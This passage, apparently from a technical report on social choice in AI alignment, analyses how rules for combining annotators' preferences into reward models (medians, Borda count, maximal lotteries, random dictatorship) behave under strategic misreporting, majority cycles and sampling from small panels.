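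An annotator may gain very little by misreporting, even when the ratio is large. One vote in a large panel barely moves the result, so an annotator can reduce its distance from their target severalfold only if the two were already very close. Misreporting may be more dangerous when many annotators do it. An annotator's best lie is usually to report something closer to the most polarised direction, which stretches the reports further along that direction and gives everyone more reason to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the dimensions first to weaken pulls along polarised ones, but they leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists.

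If annotators prefer vectors closer to their own, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting alone. Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that the median and its versions with phantoms are the only continuous, strategyproof rules in two dimensions that treat all annotators alike. However, a group can still gain by misreporting together. The three annotators whose median was (0, 0, 0) are each at a distance of 1 from it. If they all reported (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the median would move there, and each would be at a distance of 0.82.

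This is consistent with the disc example, where the annotator's lie moved the median further from their true weights, from a distance of 2 to 2.24, but produced a system that suited them better. So a developer can't use the bounds on the geometric median to determine how much annotators could gain from the trained system.

### Corrupted scores from model judges

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tests how well the geometric median withstands bad reports. It studies panels of three language models that score answers on several qualities, and combines the three score vectors by taking their geometric median instead of the usual average. The researchers collected scores from 13 models on three datasets, replaced up to half of the scores with corrupted ones, and measured the error against reference scores.

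The most informative test replaced each corrupted score with the top or bottom of the scale, chosen at random. With 30% corruption on HelpSteer2, a panel of three small models had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The largest single model, with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 at the same corruption rate. The coordinate-wise median did as well as the geometric median in the other tests but worse in this one. On clean scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

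The most dramatic result is less meaningful. When the corrupted scores were far out of range, averaging had an error of about 4,951 and ROPOLL about 9.2. Both results were useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and rejecting out-of-range scores would have prevented the problem.

Acharya and colleagues also prove an error bound that holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2) for a panel of N judges. The margin β must be less than one half, so for three independent judges the guaranteed probability is at most about 31%. The argument for small panels therefore depends on the experiments.

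These experiments test robustness to corrupted scores, not incentives to misreport. A program inserted the corrupted scores without regard to anyone's preferences, and every answer had a reference score to recover. Strategic annotators would choose their lies to suit the aggregation rule, as in the example with (0.25, 2.17), and when annotators hold different values, there is no single correct vector.

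### Neural reward models

The median of a weight makes sense only if the weight plays the same role in every annotator's model. In neural networks it usually doesn't, because different parameter settings can produce identical scores. Suppose three annotators have exactly the same preferences, and each annotator's network adds the outputs of three internal units, each of which responds to one feature. Training assigns the features to the units in a different order for each annotator, and the first unit's input weights are (1, 0, 0) in one network, (0, 1, 0) in another and (0, 0, 1) in the third. Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The same happens to the other two units, so the combined network gives every answer the same score even though the annotators agree completely.

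Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards to future work. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a linear model can still capture complicated preferences if the features are rich enough. For example, a developer could freeze all but the last layer of a trained network and fit that layer's weights for each annotator, so that the weights refer to the same features for everyone. Freedman's low-rank reward model also has this form.

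The last layer of a learned model can have thousands of features, and with 4,000 features and 40 annotators √(d/k) is 10. Learned features also have no natural axes, and the coordinate-wise median depends on the axes. For annotators with weights (0, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 1), the median is (1, 3). If the developer instead takes medians of the sum and the difference of the two weights and converts back, the result is (0.5, 2.5), which weights the second feature five times as heavily as the first rather than three times. Rotating the axes doesn't affect the geometric median, but stretching one of them does. The developer must also fix the features without using the panel's labels, because otherwise annotators could influence the features, which the theorems don't cover.

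Voting on each query avoids comparing parameters. Each annotator can have their own neural reward model, and the developer only needs to know which of two answers each model scores higher. If the system can answer every query independently, no annotator gains by misreporting their preferences, whether or not their rewards are linear. A single trained network doesn't fully meet that condition, because adjusting it on one query changes its answers to others.

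## What aggregation rules do when preferences are not single-peaked

The median protects against lying only if every annotator's preferences have a single peak, and one exception can be enough to break it. Suppose a developer offers three levels of medical caution: 0 (a frank answer), 5 (an answer full of warnings) and 10 (a referral to a doctor). Three annotators rank them like this:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
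|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Annotators 1 and 2 have single-peaked preferences. Annotator 3 prefers a referral (10), then a frank answer (0), and likes the compromise (5) least. The three ideals are 0, 5 and 10, so the median is 5, annotator 3's last choice. If annotator 3 reports an ideal of 0 instead of 10, the median falls to 0, their second choice.

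The median also no longer wins every majority vote. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer 0 to 5, annotators 2 and 3 prefer 10 to 0, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer 5 to 10. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. Reordering the options on the line wouldn't make these preferences single-peaked, because single-peaked preferences over three options never put the middle option last, and here every option is some annotator's last choice.

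### One panel under several rules

Now call the three levels A, B and C, and suppose there are seven annotators. Three rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Even if everyone is honest, common rules give different results:

| Rule | Result | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A | 0.57 |
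| Borda count or pooled reward model | A | 0.57 |
| Median of the ideal levels | B | 0.50 |
| Run-off, A against B first | C | 0.43 |
| Run-off, B against C first | A | 0.57 |
| Run-off, A against C first | B | 0.50 |
| Random dictatorship | A 3/7, B 2/7, C 2/7 | 0.51 |
| Maximal lottery | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that everyone gets 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last.

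With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda scores are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of 0.19, 0 and −0.19, which imply that A beats C 59% of the time, although A wins only three of the seven votes against C. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because they form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, all three options get the same reward, because each has one win and one loss.

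In a run-off, two options face each other and the winner faces the third. Here the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

Random dictatorship picks one annotator at random and adopts their first choice. To find the maximal lottery, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. A beats B by a margin of 3 votes, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1. Against the lottery, the expected margins are

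- 3b − c for always choosing A,
- 3c − 3a for always choosing B,
- a − 3b for always choosing C.

For no option to beat the lottery, none of these can be positive. That requires 3b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ 3b, which is possible only if a and c both equal 3b. The probabilities add up to 1, so b = 1/7 and a and c are each 3/7. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C is therefore three times as likely to be chosen as B, although each has two supporters.

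If we replace one annotator who ranks the options A, B, C with one who ranks them B, C, A, the Borda scores for A, B and C become 6, 8 and 7, so B wins. The maximal lottery changes to 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, while random dictatorship moves only one seventh of the probability from A to B. This sensitivity matters when the panel is a small sample. Suppose the three rankings are split 3 to 2 to 2 among all users, and the developer draws seven annotators at random. Borda count is deterministic, but because the panel is random, it picks A 52% of the time, B 28% and C 20%, so users outside the panel effectively face a lottery.

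### Why somebody can always gain by lying

If a rule picks an option whenever most annotators rank it first, someone in the three-person cycle can gain by lying, whatever the rule picks there. If it picks 0, annotator 2 can claim that 10 is their favourite. Two of the three annotators then rank 10 first, so the result changes from annotator 2's last choice to their second. In the same way, annotator 3 can get 0 if the rule picks 5, and annotator 1 can get 5 if it picks 10.

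Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a much more general result in the 1970s. If a strategyproof rule returns one option, can return at least three different ones, and works for every possible set of rankings, then it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed annotator always gets their favourite among the possible results. The theorem does not apply to majority votes between two options, because they have only two possible results, or to the median, because it works only for single-peaked rankings.

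The theorem implies only that some set of preferences gives someone a reason to lie. On the panel of seven, no single annotator can gain by lying under Borda count, but one can in a run-off that starts with A against C. If everyone votes honestly, C wins the opening vote by 4 to 3 and then loses to B. If an annotator who ranks the options C, A, B votes for A in the opening round, A wins that round and then beats B, so the annotator gets their second choice instead of their last.

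*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) also notes that the theorem doesn't address how difficult manipulation is. Researchers have since studied how much computation it takes to find a successful lie under different rules. With three options and a small panel, the difficulty of this computation offers little protection, because an annotator who knows the other reports can try all six rankings.

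### Strategyproof lotteries

In 1977, Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries. He showed that if a rule uses only rankings, and honesty is best for every set of utilities that fits an annotator's ranking, then the rule is a random mixture of two kinds of simpler rule. One kind uses only a single annotator's ranking. The other, called a duple, can return only one of two options, which the developer fixes before seeing any reports. For example, the developer can draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. On the panel of seven, this rule gives each option a probability of one third.

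If the rule must also choose any option that everybody ranks first, and there are at least three options, only random dictatorship remains. Maximal lotteries always choose a unanimous favourite and aren't random dictatorships, so an annotator can sometimes manipulate them by misreporting. On the panel of seven, suppose one of the annotators who rank the options B, C, A reports C, B, A instead. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 to 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. B and C, the two options this annotator prefers, both become more likely, and A, the one they like least, becomes much less likely.

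Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of weights can match the average utility each person would get from random dictatorship, or from a vote on each query, because the trained system can vary its own answers. Random dictatorship therefore doesn't require a separate system for every annotator.

They also show that ordinary pooled training can be equivalent to random dictatorship, in that everyone's average utility is the same as if the system asked a random annotator how to answer each query. This requires that the training queries match those in actual use, that every annotator has the same share of the labels on each query, that people almost never pick the answer they like less, and that the finished system chooses between answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. Developers usually push the system towards the highest-scoring answer instead, which breaks the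 equivalence and makes the manipulations of Borda count possible again.

### The 1/k bound and its proof

Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to argue that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. That would be 20% for a panel of five and 2.5% for a panel of 40.

Without randomness, a strategyproof rule can choose an option with far less total utility than the best one. Suppose there are k annotators and at least four options, and each annotator gets utility 1 from their first choice, almost 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the rule is either a dictatorship or limited to two possible results. Under a dictatorship, if the dictator ranks A first and B second while everyone else ranks B first and A last, the rule picks A, with a total utility of about 1, although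 B would give almost k. If the rule can return only two options and everyone ranks both of them below two others, the total is close to zero.

For lotteries, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which each of k annotators has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, worth almost as much. Picking the shared option would give a total value of nearly k, but a random dictatorship never picks it and gives a total of about 1. Duples don't help, because there are many possible shared options and a duple can cover only two.

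This step of the proof wrongly assumes that Gibbard's theorem allows only dictatorships and duples. The theorem also allows other rules that look at one annotator's ranking. For example, the developer can pick an annotator at random and toss a coin between that person's top two options. This rule is strategyproof because naming any other pair would replace a better option with a worse one. In the constructed case, it picks the shared option half the time and gets slightly more than half of the best welfare, however many annotators there are.

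A different example restores the bound for rules that use only rankings. In it, each annotator has 100 private favourites instead of one, all worth about as much as the shared option. One annotator's ranking doesn't show which of the 101 good options the other annotators also like, so a rule that uses that ranking alone isn't guaranteed to pick the shared one more than about 1% of the time. With 40 annotators, the rule guarantees only about 3.5% of the best welfare, and adding more private favourites lowers this towards 2.5%.

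The repair doesn't cover lotteries that also respond to how strongly annotators prefer one option to another. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that no one has fully characterised the strategyproof rules of this kind, even for a finite list of options. The 1/k bound therefore holds for rules without randomness and for lotteries based only on rankings, but the published proof does not establish it for every method.

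### Why the bound is not a forecast

The worst case is unlikely in practice because it requires annotators whose favourites are worthless to everyone else, and the repaired version also requires thousands of options. Annotators who compare real answers usually agree on some things, such as preferring a clear answer to a confused one.

Random dictatorship also has a much better guarantee when there are few options. Suppose utilities are never negative and everyone gets 1 from their favourite. If n_x of the k annotators favour option x, the rule picks x with probability n_x/k and then gives a total of at least n_x. The expected total is therefore at least

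Σ n_x²/k, which is never less than k/m for m options.

Since the best possible total is k, a developer choosing among three reward models gets at least a third of the best possible welfare with any panel. On the panel of seven, random dictatorship gets 89% of the best possible welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. The language model data came from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, with each answer described by 15 features. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. In the trolley and language model data, they disagreed about direction as well, but the pattern that produces the worst case still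 didn't appear.

The allergy example has that pattern, with a few people feeling strongly and a large majority leaning mildly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can then deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. Their result looks worse than 1/k because they measure welfare as the gain over tossing a coin between two answers, so a rule that does no better than the coin scores zero. Their tests are encouraging, but every query had only two answers, which avoids cycles, and some annotators ended up worse off than under a coin toss.

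### When the rule sees only a sample

Qiu's impossibility theorems apply to questions with three or more options. He starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which covers rules for turning individual rankings into one collective ranking. With at least three options, no such rule can handle every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, order each pair according to people's views of that pair alone, and avoid a dictator.

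Qiu adapts these conditions to samples. He allows the rule to break them sometimes, as long as the probability of this shrinks exponentially as the sample grows:

- Unanimity: if everyone in the population prefers x to y, the rule doesn't reverse them.
- Independence: if two populations are split in the same way between x and y, the rule orders x and y in the same way for both.
- Convergence: if the population isn't split exactly evenly between x and y, the rule settles on one order.

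His weak impossibility theorem states that no rule meets all three conditions if there are at least three options and the rule can return any ranking. The theorem has no separate condition against dictators because the rule treats people as interchangeable.

In the proof, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs and gives everyone in a bloc the same ranking. No pair can be tied, so by convergence the rule settles on a single collective ranking as the sample grows. With the blocs as voters, the rule would then satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, which is impossible. More labels therefore can't solve the problem, because the conflict exists in the population itself.

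Random dictatorship violates convergence, because its result keeps changing however large the sample is. Borda count violates independence. On the panel of seven, A scores 8 and C scores 6. If the three annotators who rank the options A, B, C moved B to the top, no annotator's ranking of A relative to C would change. But A's score would fall to 5 while C's stayed at 6, so C would rank above A.

A real reward model may be unable to produce every ranking, and Qiu's strong theorem covers this case. Roughly, the impossibility remains if the model can put at least three answers to some prompt in any order while leaving everything else unchanged. Large neural networks can probably do this on many prompts. The theorem doesn't apply to a set of reward models that each favour one level of caution and score the others by their distance from it, because none of them could rank level 5 below both level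 0 and level 10. Qiu proves that some restricted sets of rankings allow a rule that meets all the conditions, but doesn't determine exactly which sets do.

Developers who can accept the loss of independence still get a useful guarantee. Suppose a rule scores each candidate result by how well it matches the sampled rankings and picks the one with the highest average. Qiu shows that its population score is within 2ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of independently sampled rankings is of order

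(number of issues × N × ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where N is the number of options per issue.

### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues simulated mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, with all mixes equally likely, and found that about 6% produced a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

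Suppose three annotators each rank n answers at random. For any three answers, 12 of the 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings produce a majority cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. If we divide the n answers into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 44% among 30 answers and at least about 85% among 100.

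Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues also prove the result for the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and people tend to rank answers with higher weights first. The weights must stay within fixed limits. In this model a random person prefers x to y with probability

w_x/(w_x + w_y).

In the population as a whole, a majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher weight, so cycles can occur only if weights are tied. The cycles in the theorem come from the small panel. Liu and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that reward models can't represent human preferences. For a developer who cares about unseen users, the result also means that a small panel comparing many answers will probably produce cycles even if the users' preferences have none.

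If one answer beats all the others, a cycle among the rest doesn't affect the choice. Liu and colleagues show that such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. Assuming no answer is overwhelmingly better than the others, the probability of a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, and almost in proportion to 1/n with a large panel. When there is no such winner, Nash learning, which looks for a maximal lottery, spreads its probability over at least three answers.

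### How often real preferences cycle

Cycles occur in elections but seem uncommon. In a 2014 review, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 among 265 elections, or 9.4%. That percentage may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a study of an election with a cycle than one without. Liu and colleagues cite an example that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found among Danish voters.

There is much less evidence about annotators. To find a cycle, a developer needs several people's votes on all three pairs among the same three answers, and most preference datasets have only one annotator per item. Even with those votes, sampling error produces false cycles. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, so there is no cycle. If five new annotators judge each pair, their majorities will form a cycle 22% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time with 101 annotators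 per pair.

Small panels can also miss real cycles. Suppose 3/7 of users rank A > B > C, 2/7 rank B > C > A, and 2/7 rank C > A > B. A random panel of seven has a 44% chance of showing the cycle. The chance rises to about 82% with 41 annotators and 93% with 101.

Cycles are common in some comparisons of language models where the voters are metrics, not people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses six metrics, including accuracy, speed and output length, to rank models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. But the search covered every set of three metrics and every set of three models, so it would probably have found a cycle even if cycles were rare. Speed and accuracy also conflict more systematically than two people's tastes usually do.

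A single language model can produce cyclic preferences when it repeatedly chooses between pairs of items. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings, with different rankings determining different answers. A developer who uses one language model as the only judge could therefore still get a cycle.

Requiring single-peaked preferences is stricter than requiring no cycles. For m options in a fixed order on a line, 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked, which is 67% for three options, 13% for five and 0.003% for eleven. Real rankings of caution levels are far from random, so many more of them should be single-peaked. But with eleven levels, an annotator has many chances to depart slightly from the pattern.

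### Preferences that are nearly single-peaked

If only a few annotators have two peaks, the median still works fairly well. Suppose they make up a share s of the panel. At least half of all annotators have ideals at or below the median, and those among them with a single peak prefer the median to any higher level. The same argument applies to lower levels, so the median gets at least a share 1/2 − s of the votes against any rival. If s is 10%, the median can lose a majority vote by at most 60 to 40.

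Only annotators with two peaks have a reason to lie, and a single liar can move the median only as far as the next report. In the panel with ideals 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, one liar could lower the median from 4 to 3. In a large panel, neighbouring reports are usually close together, so the effect on users is small.

The larger risk is that the median will be a compromise that two-peaked users don't want. If half of users want either 0 or 10 and hate everything in between, very few people may like the median. Annotators' ideal levels alone won't reveal this, so the developer should also ask some annotators to compare the median with both ends of the scale.

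### Fewer options and separate questions

With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof and can't produce a cycle, but someone has to choose the two options. On the panel of seven, dropping C makes A win, dropping A makes B win, and dropping B makes C win, so if the developer draws up the shortlist, the developer decides the result. If the annotators vote on the shortlist, they again have a reason to lie. The shortlist may also exclude an option unseen users would have preferred before anyone on the panel has compared it with the others.

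Another approach is to split the choice into yes-or-no questions and vote on each feature separately. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, this is strategyproof if whether someone wants a feature doesn't depend on which others are present (separable preferences), but there may still be an alternative that everyone prefers to the result.

Suppose three annotators vote separately on whether answers should include jokes, statistics and personal stories. Each annotator gains 1 from each of two features and loses 3 from the third, and each dislikes a different feature. All three features pass by two votes to one. Everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, although plain answers would have given them 0. If the annotators are typical of users, the whole population is worse off.

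### What lotteries cost users

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a system should return the option that beats every other by majority, if one exists, and otherwise use a lottery to reflect the lack of agreement. Maximal lotteries do this, and their worst-case distortion is lower than that of Borda count. But a lottery doesn't necessarily give each group a fair share. For example, B and C have the same number of supporters on the panel of seven but very different probabilities.

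Random dictatorship gives each view a chance of being chosen equal to its share of the panel, and it removes the incentive to lie. If the developer draws the panel at random from all users, picking a random member is the same as picking a random user, so a larger panel doesn't improve expected welfare. A larger panel does make the result less variable if the system draws a new annotator for every prompt, but if the developer draws only once, all users get a system built for one person.

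The rule also gives dangerous views a share of conversations. If one of 40 annotators would leave out every allergy warning, the system leaves out those warnings in 2.5% of conversations. With millions of users, that could do a lot of harm. A developer can exclude dangerous options before the draw, but this means deciding some questions without the panel.

### Deliberation before voting

Discussion can make preferences more single-peaked without making people agree. Participants may come to see a question as a choice along one scale, such as safety against frankness, while still wanting different points on it. In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups with balanced briefing materials. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single scale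 tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants didn't generally agree more about what to do after deliberating.

Having the panel deliberate would make cycles less likely and the median safer to use. But users haven't taken part in that discussion. The panel's judgments show what users might want if they had considered the question carefully, which can differ from what they want when they use the system. The panel may also reject an answer that seems reasonable to most users.

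Discussion also makes annotators' views less independent. Suppose 100 annotators deliberate in groups of ten, and this creates a correlation of 0.1 between the final views of people in the same group. By the clustering formula for repeated labels, the panel is then as informative as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53, independent people. Annotators also learn what the others want. If some preferences still have two peaks, this makes it easier for annotators to find a lie that gets them an outcome they prefer.

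### Several reward models instead of one

If the developer doesn't have to choose one system for everyone, it can avoid the conflict. With three reward models, everyone on the panel of seven can have their first choice, which raises average utility from 0.57 to 1. An annotator who chooses only their own assistant also has no reason to lie about their preferences.

The benefit depends on matching new users with the right model. If a user gets the right model with probability q and otherwise gets one of the other two at random, their expected utility is q + 0.25(1 − q), so the matching has to be right more than 43% of the time to beat giving everyone A. A group with no annotators may have no suitable model. The developer also needs a default for people who haven't answered questions, and choosing it again requires an aggregation rule.

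People may also care what other users' assistants do. The Stanford chapter calls these preferences nosy, and its example is not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. It describes a paradox that Amartya Sen published in 1970 about two people and a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

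Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it, and Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each person may decide about their own reading, the group ranking therefore puts Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. Giving users separate reward models therefore removes cycles only when people are willing not to interfere with each other's systems.
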